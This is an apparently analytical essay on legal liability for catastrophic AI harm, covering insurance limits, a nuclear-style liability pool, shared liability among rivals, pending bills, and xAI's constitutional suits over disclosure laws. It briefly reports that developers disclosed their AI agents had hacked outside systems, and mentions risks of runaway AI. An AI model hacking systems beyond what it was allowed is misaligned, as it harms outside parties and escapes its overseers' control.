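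Anthropic similarly warns investors that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages on risks in the 335-page filing. Companies have to disclose what could hurt their investors, so these pages are not an estimate of how likely a disaster is. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that they contain little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish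 a second prospectus for the public.

Most liability policies did not mention AI in 2025. Trout reports that insurance brokers generally expected these policies to cover small accidents, such as a chatbot's false statement, partly because courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favor. But more insurers were adding exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could choose to adopt from January 2026, so coverage now varies from policy to policy.

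For catastrophes, the older exclusions matter more. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single error. If that limit is $5 million and one error leads to fifty lawsuits, the insurer pays $5 million in total. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks.

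### Whether insurers could make AI safer

An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect a developer, charge more for dangerous practices, refuse cover, or pay for safety research. But insurance also weakens the developer's reason to be careful, and insurers sometimes compete for customers by charging too little or accepting superficial checks. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks that for catastrophic risks the benefits could outweigh these problems if the government required the right kind of cover.

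He was surprised to conclude that developers' inability to pay full damages is not the main reason to require it. He thinks other pressures are at least as strong, including the race for customers, founders' overconfidence, and rivals' ability to benefit from a developer's safety research without paying for it. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

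That is an intuition, not evidence, and it is about the wrong thing, a fixed sum of cash, whereas an insurance premium can rise when a developer behaves recklessly. The premium might still be too small to matter. If the chance of a $20 billion claim were 1 percent a year, cover would cost at least $200 million, which is about 0.3 percent of what Anthropic earns in a year at its third-quarter rate. An insurer would have much more influence if the law required cover and the insurer could refuse to provide it, because a refusal would then work like the loss of a license.

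A developer could avoid a strict insurer by finding a lenient one. Trout would therefore encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. It would cover a few large developers for catastrophes only. Because it would pay for an accident at any of them, it would gain from safety research that helped them all. He would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it alone owned, since that would leave the risk inside the same group of companies.

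### The nuclear precedent

The United States already has a system of this kind for nuclear power. When companies first considered building reactors in the 1950s, insurers offered only $60 million of cover, and the companies would not risk being liable for more. Congress responded in 1957 by passing the Price-Anderson Act, which originally added $500 million of government money and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. Industry payments later replaced the government's share.

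Today the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor to an industry pool, which it can spread over more than six years. There are roughly 95 reactors, so the insurance and the pool total just over $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that total, although the act commits Congress to consider further help. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and no accident has required money from the pool.

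Unlike limited liability, this cap protects the company as well as its shareholders. If Congress copied the system for AI and set the limit at $20 billion, Anthropic could do $131 billion of harm and keep $111 billion that victims could otherwise have claimed. But Mistral's victims would gain almost the whole $20 billion, because Mistral itself could have paid them very little.

The cap is therefore a subsidy to any operator that could have paid more than the limit. It also makes cover cheaper by relieving insurers and other operators of the largest losses. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, in a case where the trial court had found that the plants would probably not have been built without it. Estimates of the subsidy's value vary widely because nobody knows how likely a very large accident is. The economists Dubin and Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor in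 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at $600,000 in 2008. The compulsory insurance and the pool have the opposite effect, because they make operators pay for cover that some of them would not have bought.

Trout argues for a similar bargain for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for a narrow set of catastrophes, up to a limit, and victims could not sue anyone else. He also suggests that the government insure disasters that private insurers won't cover and charge developers according to their risk. No government could pay out after human extinction, but the charge would still make dangerous work more expensive beforehand.

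### Making rivals pay

Friedman, who was a law student when he published his proposal, argues that if an AI developer caused more harm than it could pay for, all the others should have to cover the excess. He calls this shared residual liability. It resembles the nuclear pool and the funds through which American insurance companies pay the customers of a failed insurer. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which regulators might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

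Suppose a developer does $300 billion of harm and can pay only $100 billion. A rival liable for 30 percent of the shortfall would owe $60 billion. If the chance of this is 1 percent a year, the rival's expected loss from someone else's carelessness is $600 million a year. Friedman argues that developers would respond by inspecting one another, agreeing on safety standards and sharing tools that make AI systems easier to control. They know more about the technology than officials do and can act faster.

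The nuclear industry offers some support for this. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, and an industry insurer uses the institute's ratings when setting premiums. But a federal agency also licenses reactors and can shut them down, so the industry's record doesn't show what shared liability would achieve alone.

Free riding is one difficulty. Suppose an inspection program that costs $500 million a year would halve the chance of the $300 billion disaster. The program would save the rivals a combined $1 billion a year, but the rival with a 30 percent share would save only $300 million. That company would not pay for the program alone, and each rival would prefer the others to pay.

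The developers could solve that problem by agreeing to share the cost. Such agreements could also help them fix prices, delay products or set standards that new competitors could not meet. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be lawful under competition law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. A wider exemption would make it easier to disguise a cartel as a safety agreement.

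A developer might also take more risks if its rivals had to pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has nothing left. He would consider exceptions for a developer whose bankruptcy might be dangerous, for example because a less careful company would buy its technology. He also argues that developers already take risks at other people's expense. At present, victims bear the losses that a developer can't pay for, and they have far less power than a rival developer to demand changes.

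Friedman wants safer developers to owe less, but his formula could weaken that incentive because it uses computing power and revenue, which measure size better than caution. Anthropic would owe more than a reckless startup, and it would get no discount for careful testing unless the formula also counted testing. Anthropic could also do little about a foreign developer that refused inspection.

The rivals' ability to pay is uncertain as well. A disaster might frighten customers and investors away from every AI company just when those companies had to pay. A developer that sells only AI could not draw on other businesses, as Alphabet could.

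### Proposals to change developers' liability

A developer's liability must be established before its rivals or insurers owe anything. In July, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), which calls for strict liability when the most powerful systems cause catastrophes. The law already applies that rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to extend it to AI under current law if they see AI as socially useful, so legislators would probably have to act.

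Tsalidis warns that one AI failure could do more harm than any victim, insurer or business using the system could absorb. That supports making developers responsible, but strict liability doesn't increase the amount a developer can pay. Without compulsory insurance or a shared pool of money, strict liability would change Alphabet's behavior more than Mistral's, because Alphabet has more money to lose.

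Several proposals appeared in Congress in the autumn of 2026, after developers disclosed that their AI agents had hacked outside systems. None had become law as of October.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy bill | Make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment when agents hack | Introduced in the Senate by October 1, 2026 |
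| CLAIM Act | Make it easier for outsiders harmed by AI agents to sue developers | Discussion draft released October 7, 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Treat AI systems as products, so that victims can sue over defects | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |

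Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley described his plan for the hacking bill around the time of a hearing on September 30. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that he introduced it with Senator Chris Murphy. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill would offer little to people injured by ordinary carelessness. At the hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead.

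Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help people who had no dealings with the developer (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The cap is hardest to defend when it applies to these tort creditors. On the day Trahan released the bill, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relies less on lawsuits, since the government could stop a release before anyone was hurt. But if its override of state laws extended to ordinary injury claims, victims could lose their main way to sue.

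Under the older AI LEAD Act, a business that uses someone else's AI system could ask a court to drop it from a case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A business that built its product on a model from a tiny developer that might be unable to pay could not count on that protection, so it would have a reason to check the developer's finances or buy its own insurance.

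The Trump administration has less interest in new laws. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. But there are few precedents on who is liable for an AI agent's actions. Their approach also gives the least protection against developers with little to lose, who would not face strict rules and could not pay the damages they owed.

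Some proposals would reduce developers' liability in exchange for approved safety practices. In 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball proposed voluntary certification of developers by private bodies under government supervision. Certified developers would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. A California bill, SB 813, contained a similar idea but did not become law that year.

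Such an exemption would go further than limited liability, because a certified developer could owe nothing for harm it could easily pay for. A criminal might use a model to do $10 billion of damage, and the victims would have no claim on Anthropic's $131 billion. Defenders can answer that certification might prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits, especially at developers with little money. That depends on the certifiers, who might compete for customers by being lenient. Nuclear operators are also protected from the largest claims, but victims get a $16 billion fund in return. Congress or a state could require certified AI developers to provide a similar fund.

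### Requiring unlimited liability companies

Another suggestion is to require AI developers to be unlimited liability companies, so that their owners would have to pay what the company could not. Congress has mostly debated the liability of developers rather than that of their shareholders. Anthropic, a Delaware corporation, could voluntarily make its shareholders liable for its debts by amending its certificate of incorporation. A British developer could also become an unlimited company, but it could not then offer its shares to the public.

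Limited liability could make a large difference to Anthropic's victims. In the earlier example, Anthropic owes $500 billion to victims and $200 billion to other creditors but has only $131 billion. The $569 billion shortfall is about a quarter of what its shares were worth in early December. If shareholders owed the difference in proportion to their shares, someone with $10,000 of stock would lose the $10,000 and owe another $2,600, and many shareholders could pay what they owed.

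More than a quarter of that $2,600 would benefit lenders and suppliers, who chose to deal with the company. Hansmann and Kraakman would keep the cap for those debts. Because the company has $895 billion of commitments, a rule that covered contracts as well as torts could scare off investors for reasons that have little to do with safety.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, through a single share with no right to profits. A trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. A rule that charged owners according to their financial stakes would collect nothing from the founders' company or the trust, even though they control Anthropic. Controller liability might reach both, but they may have little money of their own.

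If only Google DeepMind, and not Alphabet, had to give up limited liability, Alphabet would have to pay as its shareholder, but Alphabet's own shareholders would still be protected. At Mistral, victims might have to pursue investment funds in several countries, and then those funds' own investors.

Even at Anthropic, the investor with $10,000 of stock would owe about $74,000 if the harm were as large as the pandemic's $16 trillion. Many small shareholders could not pay that much.

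## The rights AI companies claim in court, and how courts treat limited liability

A developer that dislikes a proposed law can lobby legislators to change it. Anthropic, for example, proposed its own draft bill in October 2026. Legislators can ignore a company's draft for any reason, and the company must still obey whatever they pass. A company that claims a constitutional right asks for more, because a judge who agrees can block a law regardless of how many legislators voted for it. The argument from limited liability concerns these constitutional claims, not lobbying, since a company can lobby for light regulation without saying that heavier regulation would violate its liberty.

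Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models and now belongs to SpaceX, has repeatedly claimed such rights. Its legal name is X.AI LLC. The owners of an LLC, or limited liability company, have much the same protection as shareholders.

### xAI's case against California

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their models. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there was and whether it contained personal information. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models released since January 2022. It contains no penalties of its own, but the state could probably enforce it through its unfair competition law, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

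xAI sued three days before the law took effect. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives most space to property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can count as property. xAI says rivals could use the sources and size of its datasets to find gaps in their own training. Once the information is public, its value as a secret is gone, so xAI argues that forced publication amounts to taking it.

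As a fallback, xAI argues that the law goes too far even if it only regulates property. To decide such a claim, courts weigh the owner's reasonable expectations, its financial loss and the character of the government's action. xAI says it began investing in these secrets in early 2023, about a year before a legislator introduced the bill.

xAI's speech claim rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The company also says the law is too vague to follow, because it does not define a "dataset" or explain how detailed a summary must be.

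The speech claim depends heavily on which of three tests a court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes them as follows.

| Test | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The state loses |
| Intermediate scrutiny, for commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Either side can win |
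| The *Zauderer* test, for some commercial disclosures | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome | The state wins |

On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, and so not subject to strict scrutiny, because they help customers choose between models. He was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but he still applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He also said xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning once both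 sides had produced more evidence, but an injunction requires a likelihood of winning.

Bernal rejected the vagueness claim at this stage because the law lists what a summary must include. The property claim failed because xAI had not identified its trade secrets specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. OpenAI and Anthropic published general summaries without suing, which does not help xAI's case, and xAI itself posted a short summary that it says reveals no secrets. If California accepts summaries like these, xAI will have lost very little.

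xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by November 28, and the disclosure duty remained in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The appeal is only about temporary relief, so even a win for xAI might not settle whether the law is constitutional.

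California defends the law as a way to give people facts about a product, not as something xAI owes in return for its owners' limited liability.

### The Colorado law that changed before a ruling

In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a place at school. It required developers and the businesses using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintended differences in how the systems treat groups. Developers also had to disclose how they had trained a system and what risks of discrimination it carried.

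xAI sued on April 9, 2026. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, list four claims: that the law violated free speech, burdened business between states, was too vague and denied equal protection. xAI also argued that an AI model is itself a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). A court that accepted this could treat a rule about how a model behaves as a rule about what its developer may say.

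On April 24, the federal government moved to join the case on xAI's side. The Justice Department (2026) argued that a company trying to avoid unequal results would have to treat people differently because of race or sex, and that the law wrongly exempted systems meant to increase diversity. It did not adopt the speech claim.

No judge ruled on these arguments. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a pause, partly because legislators might replace the law, and a magistrate judge granted it (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*). On May 14 the governor signed a narrower replacement about disclosing automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027 (Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026)). xAI therefore avoided the old law without establishing a right. The lawsuit's effect on the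 repeal is unclear, because the governor and attorney general had disliked parts of the law for some time and legislators had already delayed it.

### What the cases could mean for safety laws

Neither case concerns a duty to prevent a catastrophe. California's AB 2013 is about describing data, and xAI complained in its motion there that the law does not make developers warn the public about dangers. Colorado's law was about discrimination. xAI's third suit, filed in July 2026, challenges a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

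The California case could still affect safety laws, because the main ones rely on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report how they assess and reduce risks, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says a broad ruling on speech could weaken both laws and Illinois's SB 315. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose group filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that he expected the state to win, but that even unsuccessful suits do harm if they keep interrupting enforcement while models improve.

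A safety law may be harder to defend than AB 2013 because it requires judgments as well as facts. A company can state the size of a dataset, but it can only estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a virus, and experts disagree about that chance. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online businesses report on risks to children, because it required them to give opinions about harmful content. Courts have also struck down cancer warnings because scientists disputed the danger. But the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about radiation from cell phones, so a scientific dispute does not always defeat a disclosure law.

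In November 2026 the same court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If judges treat AI laws the same way, a duty to publish test results would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a duty to estimate the risk of a disaster.

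The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to any law that gives people accurate information about a commercial product. That test would protect much of what SB 53 requires, though a developer could still dispute whether a risk estimate is accurate information.

The property claim threatens safety laws less. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, and developers that build a model after a disclosure law passes cannot easily say they expected secrecy. xAI cites *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) to show that trade secrets are property. In the same case, the Supreme Court held that the government did not take a pesticide maker's property when it disclosed safety data the company had submitted knowing the rules allowed disclosure. The company had accepted disclosure in return for permission to sell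 the pesticide.

### Limited liability and corporate speech

Judges have sometimes treated the advantages of incorporation as a reason to give companies weaker rights. In the best-known example, *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Michigan law that barred corporations from using their general funds to support or oppose candidates, but let them do so from separate funds raised through voluntary donations. Justice Thurgood Marshall's majority opinion named limited liability first among the "special advantages" that state law gives corporations, along with perpetual life and favorable treatment of their assets. He reasoned that these advantages help corporations attract capital and become rich, and that a state may stop them from turning that wealth into political influence that has little to do with public support for their views.

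Justice Antonin Scalia dissented. Unlike the libertarians who deny that limited liability is a privilege, he agreed that it is a special advantage that a state need not provide. But he argued that a state could not require corporations to give up their First Amendment rights in exchange for it. Governments also give people tax breaks, contracts, jobs and cash, he said, and nobody thinks the recipients lose their right to speak about elections.

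In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), five justices overruled *Austin*. The case involved a nonprofit corporation that wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during her presidential campaign. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion quoted and adopted Scalia's statement that a state cannot require corporations to give up First Amendment rights in exchange for special advantages. Kennedy added that all speakers, including individuals, pay for speech with money they made in the economy, and that *Austin*'s reasoning would let Congress restrict newspapers owned by corporations.

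Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, replied that corporations differ from people in ways that matter to elections. He too listed limited liability and perpetual life among the differences, but he avoided the dispute about whether limited liability is a privilege. He wrote that his argument did not depend on seeing the corporation as a gift from the state. Someone who sees it as a web of private contracts could still accept that it can gather far more money than a person and has no vote or political loyalties.

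The legal philosopher Amy Sepinwall, in *Citizens United and the Ineluctable Question of Corporate Citizenship* (2012), also looks for a better reason than wealth to restrict corporations' political speech but not individuals', since rich individuals can distort elections too. She argues that corporations lack the kind of membership in a political community that entitles people to take part in its elections. That reason would apply equally to a company whose owners had unlimited liability. Limited liability is a poor dividing line for political speech in any case, because a billionaire can spend dividends from a company with limited liability on campaign advertisements, which *Austin* did not prohibit.

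None of these opinions concerns people whom a company injures and cannot compensate. In *Austin*, the Court treated limited liability as a source of wealth, and in *Citizens United* it rejected that reason for restricting speech. In neither case did it decide whether a state may impose tougher safety rules on companies because their owners would not pay for all the harm.

### Other rights of companies

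The Supreme Court has been more willing to link corporate privileges with regulation when the right at stake is privacy. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), it let a federal agency require companies to disclose information in reports, saying that corporations could not claim the same privacy as individuals. "Favors from government often carry with them an enhanced measure of regulation," Justice Robert Jackson wrote. Critics of AI companies make a similar argument.

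Corporations also cannot refuse to hand over documents because the documents would incriminate them. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Court justified this rule partly by the special privileges that corporations receive from the state. But in *Bellis v. United States* (1974), it applied the same rule to a small law partnership whose partners had no limited liability. Judges now justify the rule by saying that the records belong to an organization, so it no longer depends on limited liability.

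Limited liability came up again in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014). The family that owned a chain of craft stores objected on religious grounds to covering some contraceptives in employees' health insurance. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in dissent that people who incorporate separate themselves from the business and escape responsibility for its debts. She asked why the separation should hold only when it helps the people in control. Only one other justice joined that part of her opinion.

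The majority ruled for the family under a federal statute on religious freedom. Justice Samuel Alito answered that shopkeepers should not have to choose between protecting their religious liberty in court and using a legal form that their competitors use. His answer has the same structure as Scalia's in *Austin*, so the objection to making owners give up rights in return for limited liability extends beyond political speech.

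### When the state may attach a condition

Scalia was applying the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which says that a government that is free to refuse a benefit still may not make people give up a constitutional right to get it. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a state college could decline to renew a teacher's contract for many reasons, but not because he had publicly criticized its board. Without such a rule, a state that provides jobs, licenses and roads could pressure people into giving up almost any right.

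The doctrine allows some conditions. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace their beach house with a larger one. The commission feared that the new house would block the public's view of the ocean, but it demanded a public path along the couple's beach in return for the permit. The Court rejected the demand because a path for people already on the beach did nothing for the view from the road. It said the commission could have limited the height of the house, or even required the couple to provide a spot on their property from which the public could see the ocean. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court added that the government's demand must be roughly proportional to the harm a project would do.

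*Nollan* and *Dolan* are about land permits, and no court appears to have applied them to limited liability. By analogy, though, they suggest that the easiest conditions to defend would be those that address the losses limited liability shifts to victims. A ban on companies criticizing the governor has nothing to do with those losses, but a rule that a company running a dangerous plant must carry insurance for its neighbors addresses them directly. States already attach a condition of this kind for some professions. California lets lawyers and accountants form limited liability partnerships but requires the firms to have insurance or other security for claims against them.

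A duty to test an AI model before release would also relate to the harm that owners might not pay for. A duty to publish the results is harder to classify, because it reduces that harm by making the company speak. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that could justify taking part of a farmer's crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about disclosing the hazards of dangerous products. A state defending SB 53 would therefore want to show that advanced AI models are comparable to the pesticides in *Monsanto*.

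### The weak right to run a business

For most safety rules, a state would not need any of these arguments. Since the late 1930s, American courts have upheld ordinary economic regulation if it has a rational basis, meaning that legislators could reasonably have thought it would serve a legitimate purpose. They need not prove that they were right. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The Court accepted that the law might be wasteful in many cases but said the legislature should weigh its advantages and disadvantages.

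Courts would normally apply the same test if a state required developers to secure their models against theft, carry insurance or pass an inspection before releasing a system. They also apply it to individuals who run a business in their own names, with no cap on what they owe. The constitutional right to do business is therefore weak for reasons that have little to do with limited liability, and an AI company rarely has a strong right of this kind that a court could take away in exchange for the cap.

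A developer could still challenge a state safety law by arguing that Congress has overridden it or that it burdens business in other states, as xAI did in Colorado. Those arguments concern which government may regulate the company, so even if they succeeded, Congress could usually pass the same rule.

Speech is the main exception, so xAI's claim that a model is protected expression matters a great deal. Courts have not settled that claim. In 2025, early in a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Even if other judges do treat it as speech, they often apply a less demanding test to laws that target what something does and affect speech only incidentally. A ban on releasing a model that can break into power grids would have a good chance of passing that test. A law requiring models to express particular political opinions would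 probably fail it, whether or not the developers' owners had limited liability.

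## Whether accepting limited liability weakens a claim to liberty

American courts would uphold most safety rules for AI companies whether or not the owners had limited liability. But a company with no case in court can still tell legislators and voters that a rule violates its freedom, and the argument from limited liability is mainly an answer to that complaint. The argument's first three premises are that the law caps what owners pay for harm, that the cap benefits them, and that it shifts expected losses onto people who did not agree to bear them. A company could accept all three and still claim a right to be left alone.

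Critics need premise 4, that a claim to act without interference presupposes answering for the harm one does, to close this gap. They could fill it out in at least four ways:

- **Forfeiture:** owners who accept the cap give up the right to object to regulation.
- **Fair exchange:** the public carries the risk, so it may set terms.
- **Scope:** nobody ever had a liberty to impose serious risks without being able to pay for the harm.
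- **Lost defense:** a company cannot say that damages make regulation unnecessary if it will not pay the damages.

Suppose an AI lab with $10 billion in assets wants to release a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, of which the lab itself would bear $10 million. Its owners have another $190 billion, so without limited liability they would bear $190 million a year. The remaining $800 million would go unpaid even then, because the harm would exceed the combined assets of the lab and its owners.

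### Giving up a right by accepting a benefit

The forfeiture reading has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The cap is a privilege that the law need not give.
2. People who accept such a privilege give up the right to object when the government regulates them.
3. The lab's owners accepted the cap.
4. So the lab has no right to object to safety rules.

David Ciepley's *Neither Persons nor Associations* (2013) comes close to claiming that accepting limited liability weakens a claim to liberty. It argues that a company owes its existence to privileges granted by government and therefore cannot assert constitutional rights against government. But that argument depends on how companies are created rather than on what their owners accepted, so it would apply equally to a company whose owners had unlimited liability.

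Courts have sometimes applied a narrow kind of forfeiture. In 1946 federal officials took control of a savings and loan association in Long Beach, California, alleging that its managers had run it unlawfully and for personal gain. Shareholders sued on the association's behalf, arguing that the law allowing the takeover was unconstitutional. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. It added that people who use an act to gain the advantages of a corporation cannot challenge the act's "vital conditions". In *Wall v. Parrot Silver & Copper Co.* (1917), Justice Clarke wrote that minority shareholders who had asked for a valuation of their shares under a Montana law could not then attack that law.

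In each case, the law that gave the benefit also contained the condition. Delaware's company statute has no condition about testing AI models, so a Delaware company that challenges a California safety law is not attacking the terms of its own liability cap. Extending these rulings to every law that affects a company goes well beyond them. The broad version is mostly a popular argument. Smith, who founded a group that opposes limits on political speech, describes it in order to reject it.

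Personal bankruptcy is a good reason to doubt that accepting a benefit cancels a right. Bankruptcy law often lets a careless driver cancel a $2 million debt to someone she injured, leaving the victim unpaid. She can still criticize the government, travel and start a business. Limited liability is more generous, because shareholders are protected in advance and lose only their stake. A bankrupt debtor can lose any property that the law does not protect, or part of her income for several years, and in the United States she generally still owes debts for deliberate injuries or drunk driving. But this difference does not explain why anyone who accepts limited liability should lose unrelated rights. States deal with drivers who cannot pay by requiring nearly all drivers to carry insurance.

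Forfeiture is also hard to defend when applied to newspapers, charities and unions. Epstein, in his article *Citizens United v. FEC*, shares Justice Kennedy's worry that a state could use such reasoning to silence newspapers owned by corporations. He also recalls that Kentucky used its power over incorporation to make Berea College teach Black and white students on separate campuses, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1908.

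A defender of forfeiture could exempt newspapers because the First Amendment protects the press by name, but that reason wouldn't cover charities. It is less clear whether forfeiture would apply to unions. Justice Marshall said in *Austin* that they lacked limited liability, but a 1947 federal law protects members from having to pay many judgments against their union.

The modern doctrine that government may not grant public benefits in exchange for constitutional rights, on which Scalia relied in *Austin*, exists to prevent such abuses. Critics could avoid the doctrine by arguing that owners give up only their objections to rules about harm they would not have to pay for. But then the unpaid harm justifies those rules, whether or not the owners accepted a benefit.

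### Letting the public set terms

On the fair exchange reading, the lab keeps its rights but has to accept reasonable terms:

1. The cap makes other people carry part of the risk of the lab's work, and the lab's owners benefit.
2. People who carry a risk for someone else's benefit may set reasonable terms for carrying it.
3. The government may set those terms for them.
4. So the lab has no complaint in principle against reasonable terms, such as a duty to test its models.

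A bank bearing an expected loss of $190 million a year would charge for it or insist on safer practices, but the public had no chance to negotiate such terms.

As earlier sections described, Ralph Nader and Justice Jackson both linked corporate privileges to closer regulation. Epstein's support is more surprising because he strongly defends corporate speech. He has no doubt that Congress could make limited liability conditional on insurance against accidents caused by a company's employees, but he thinks it could not demand that the company give up free speech or its protection against searches. Applying his condition to the testing of AI models goes beyond what he says, but only slightly, because insurance and testing both deal with the harm that limited liability leaves unpaid.

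Defenders of the cap can object that the public has already received what it was owed in return for limited liability. Legislatures granted it because they expected it to bring more investment, and Smith says customers get much cheaper goods. They can add that any further demand would make companies compensate the public twice for the same protection.

This objection has two weaknesses. The people who get cheaper goods may not be the people who get hurt, and legislatures never promised companies freedom from safety rules in return for their investment. The charter of the savings association in *Fahey* even made the association subject to later amendments of the law. If lawmakers meant the cap as a subsidy for investment, they have a reason not to impose terms that cancel its benefits. Companies can fairly press that point, but it does not give them a right to keep the original terms forever.

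A more serious problem with the fair exchange argument is that it can fail to justify a precaution that is clearly worth its cost. Suppose a testing program would cost $150 million a year and halve the chance of the $1 trillion disaster, reducing expected harm by $500 million. Only $95 million of that reduction is harm that the cap shifts onto the public. If the terms must be proportional to what the cap shifts, the public could not demand the program, because it costs more than $95 million. To justify it, a critic has to count the $400 million of expected harm that owners could not have paid for even without the cap.

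The reading also depends on the disputed claim that owners would owe something without the cap. If Pilon and Kinsella are right that a passive shareholder would owe an injured stranger nothing, the public is giving that shareholder no benefit to which it could attach conditions.

### Who has the cap and who claims the right

Another difficulty for both the forfeiture and fair exchange arguments is that the cap benefits shareholders, but the company claims the right and would itself owe the whole $1 trillion.

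Sepinwall imagines a company that ignores pollution limits, pays out the extra profit as dividends and later cannot pay the fine. She agrees that its shareholders have gained at the expense of the people it harmed. But she thinks any limits on political spending should fall on those shareholders, because the company has no limited liability of its own. Smith also argues that limited liability protects the members of a group, not the group itself.

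This objection is good against restrictions on a company's speech but much weaker against a safety rule. Shareholders do not train models, so a duty to test them has to fall on the company. The shareholders still bear the cost, because testing reduces the company's profits.

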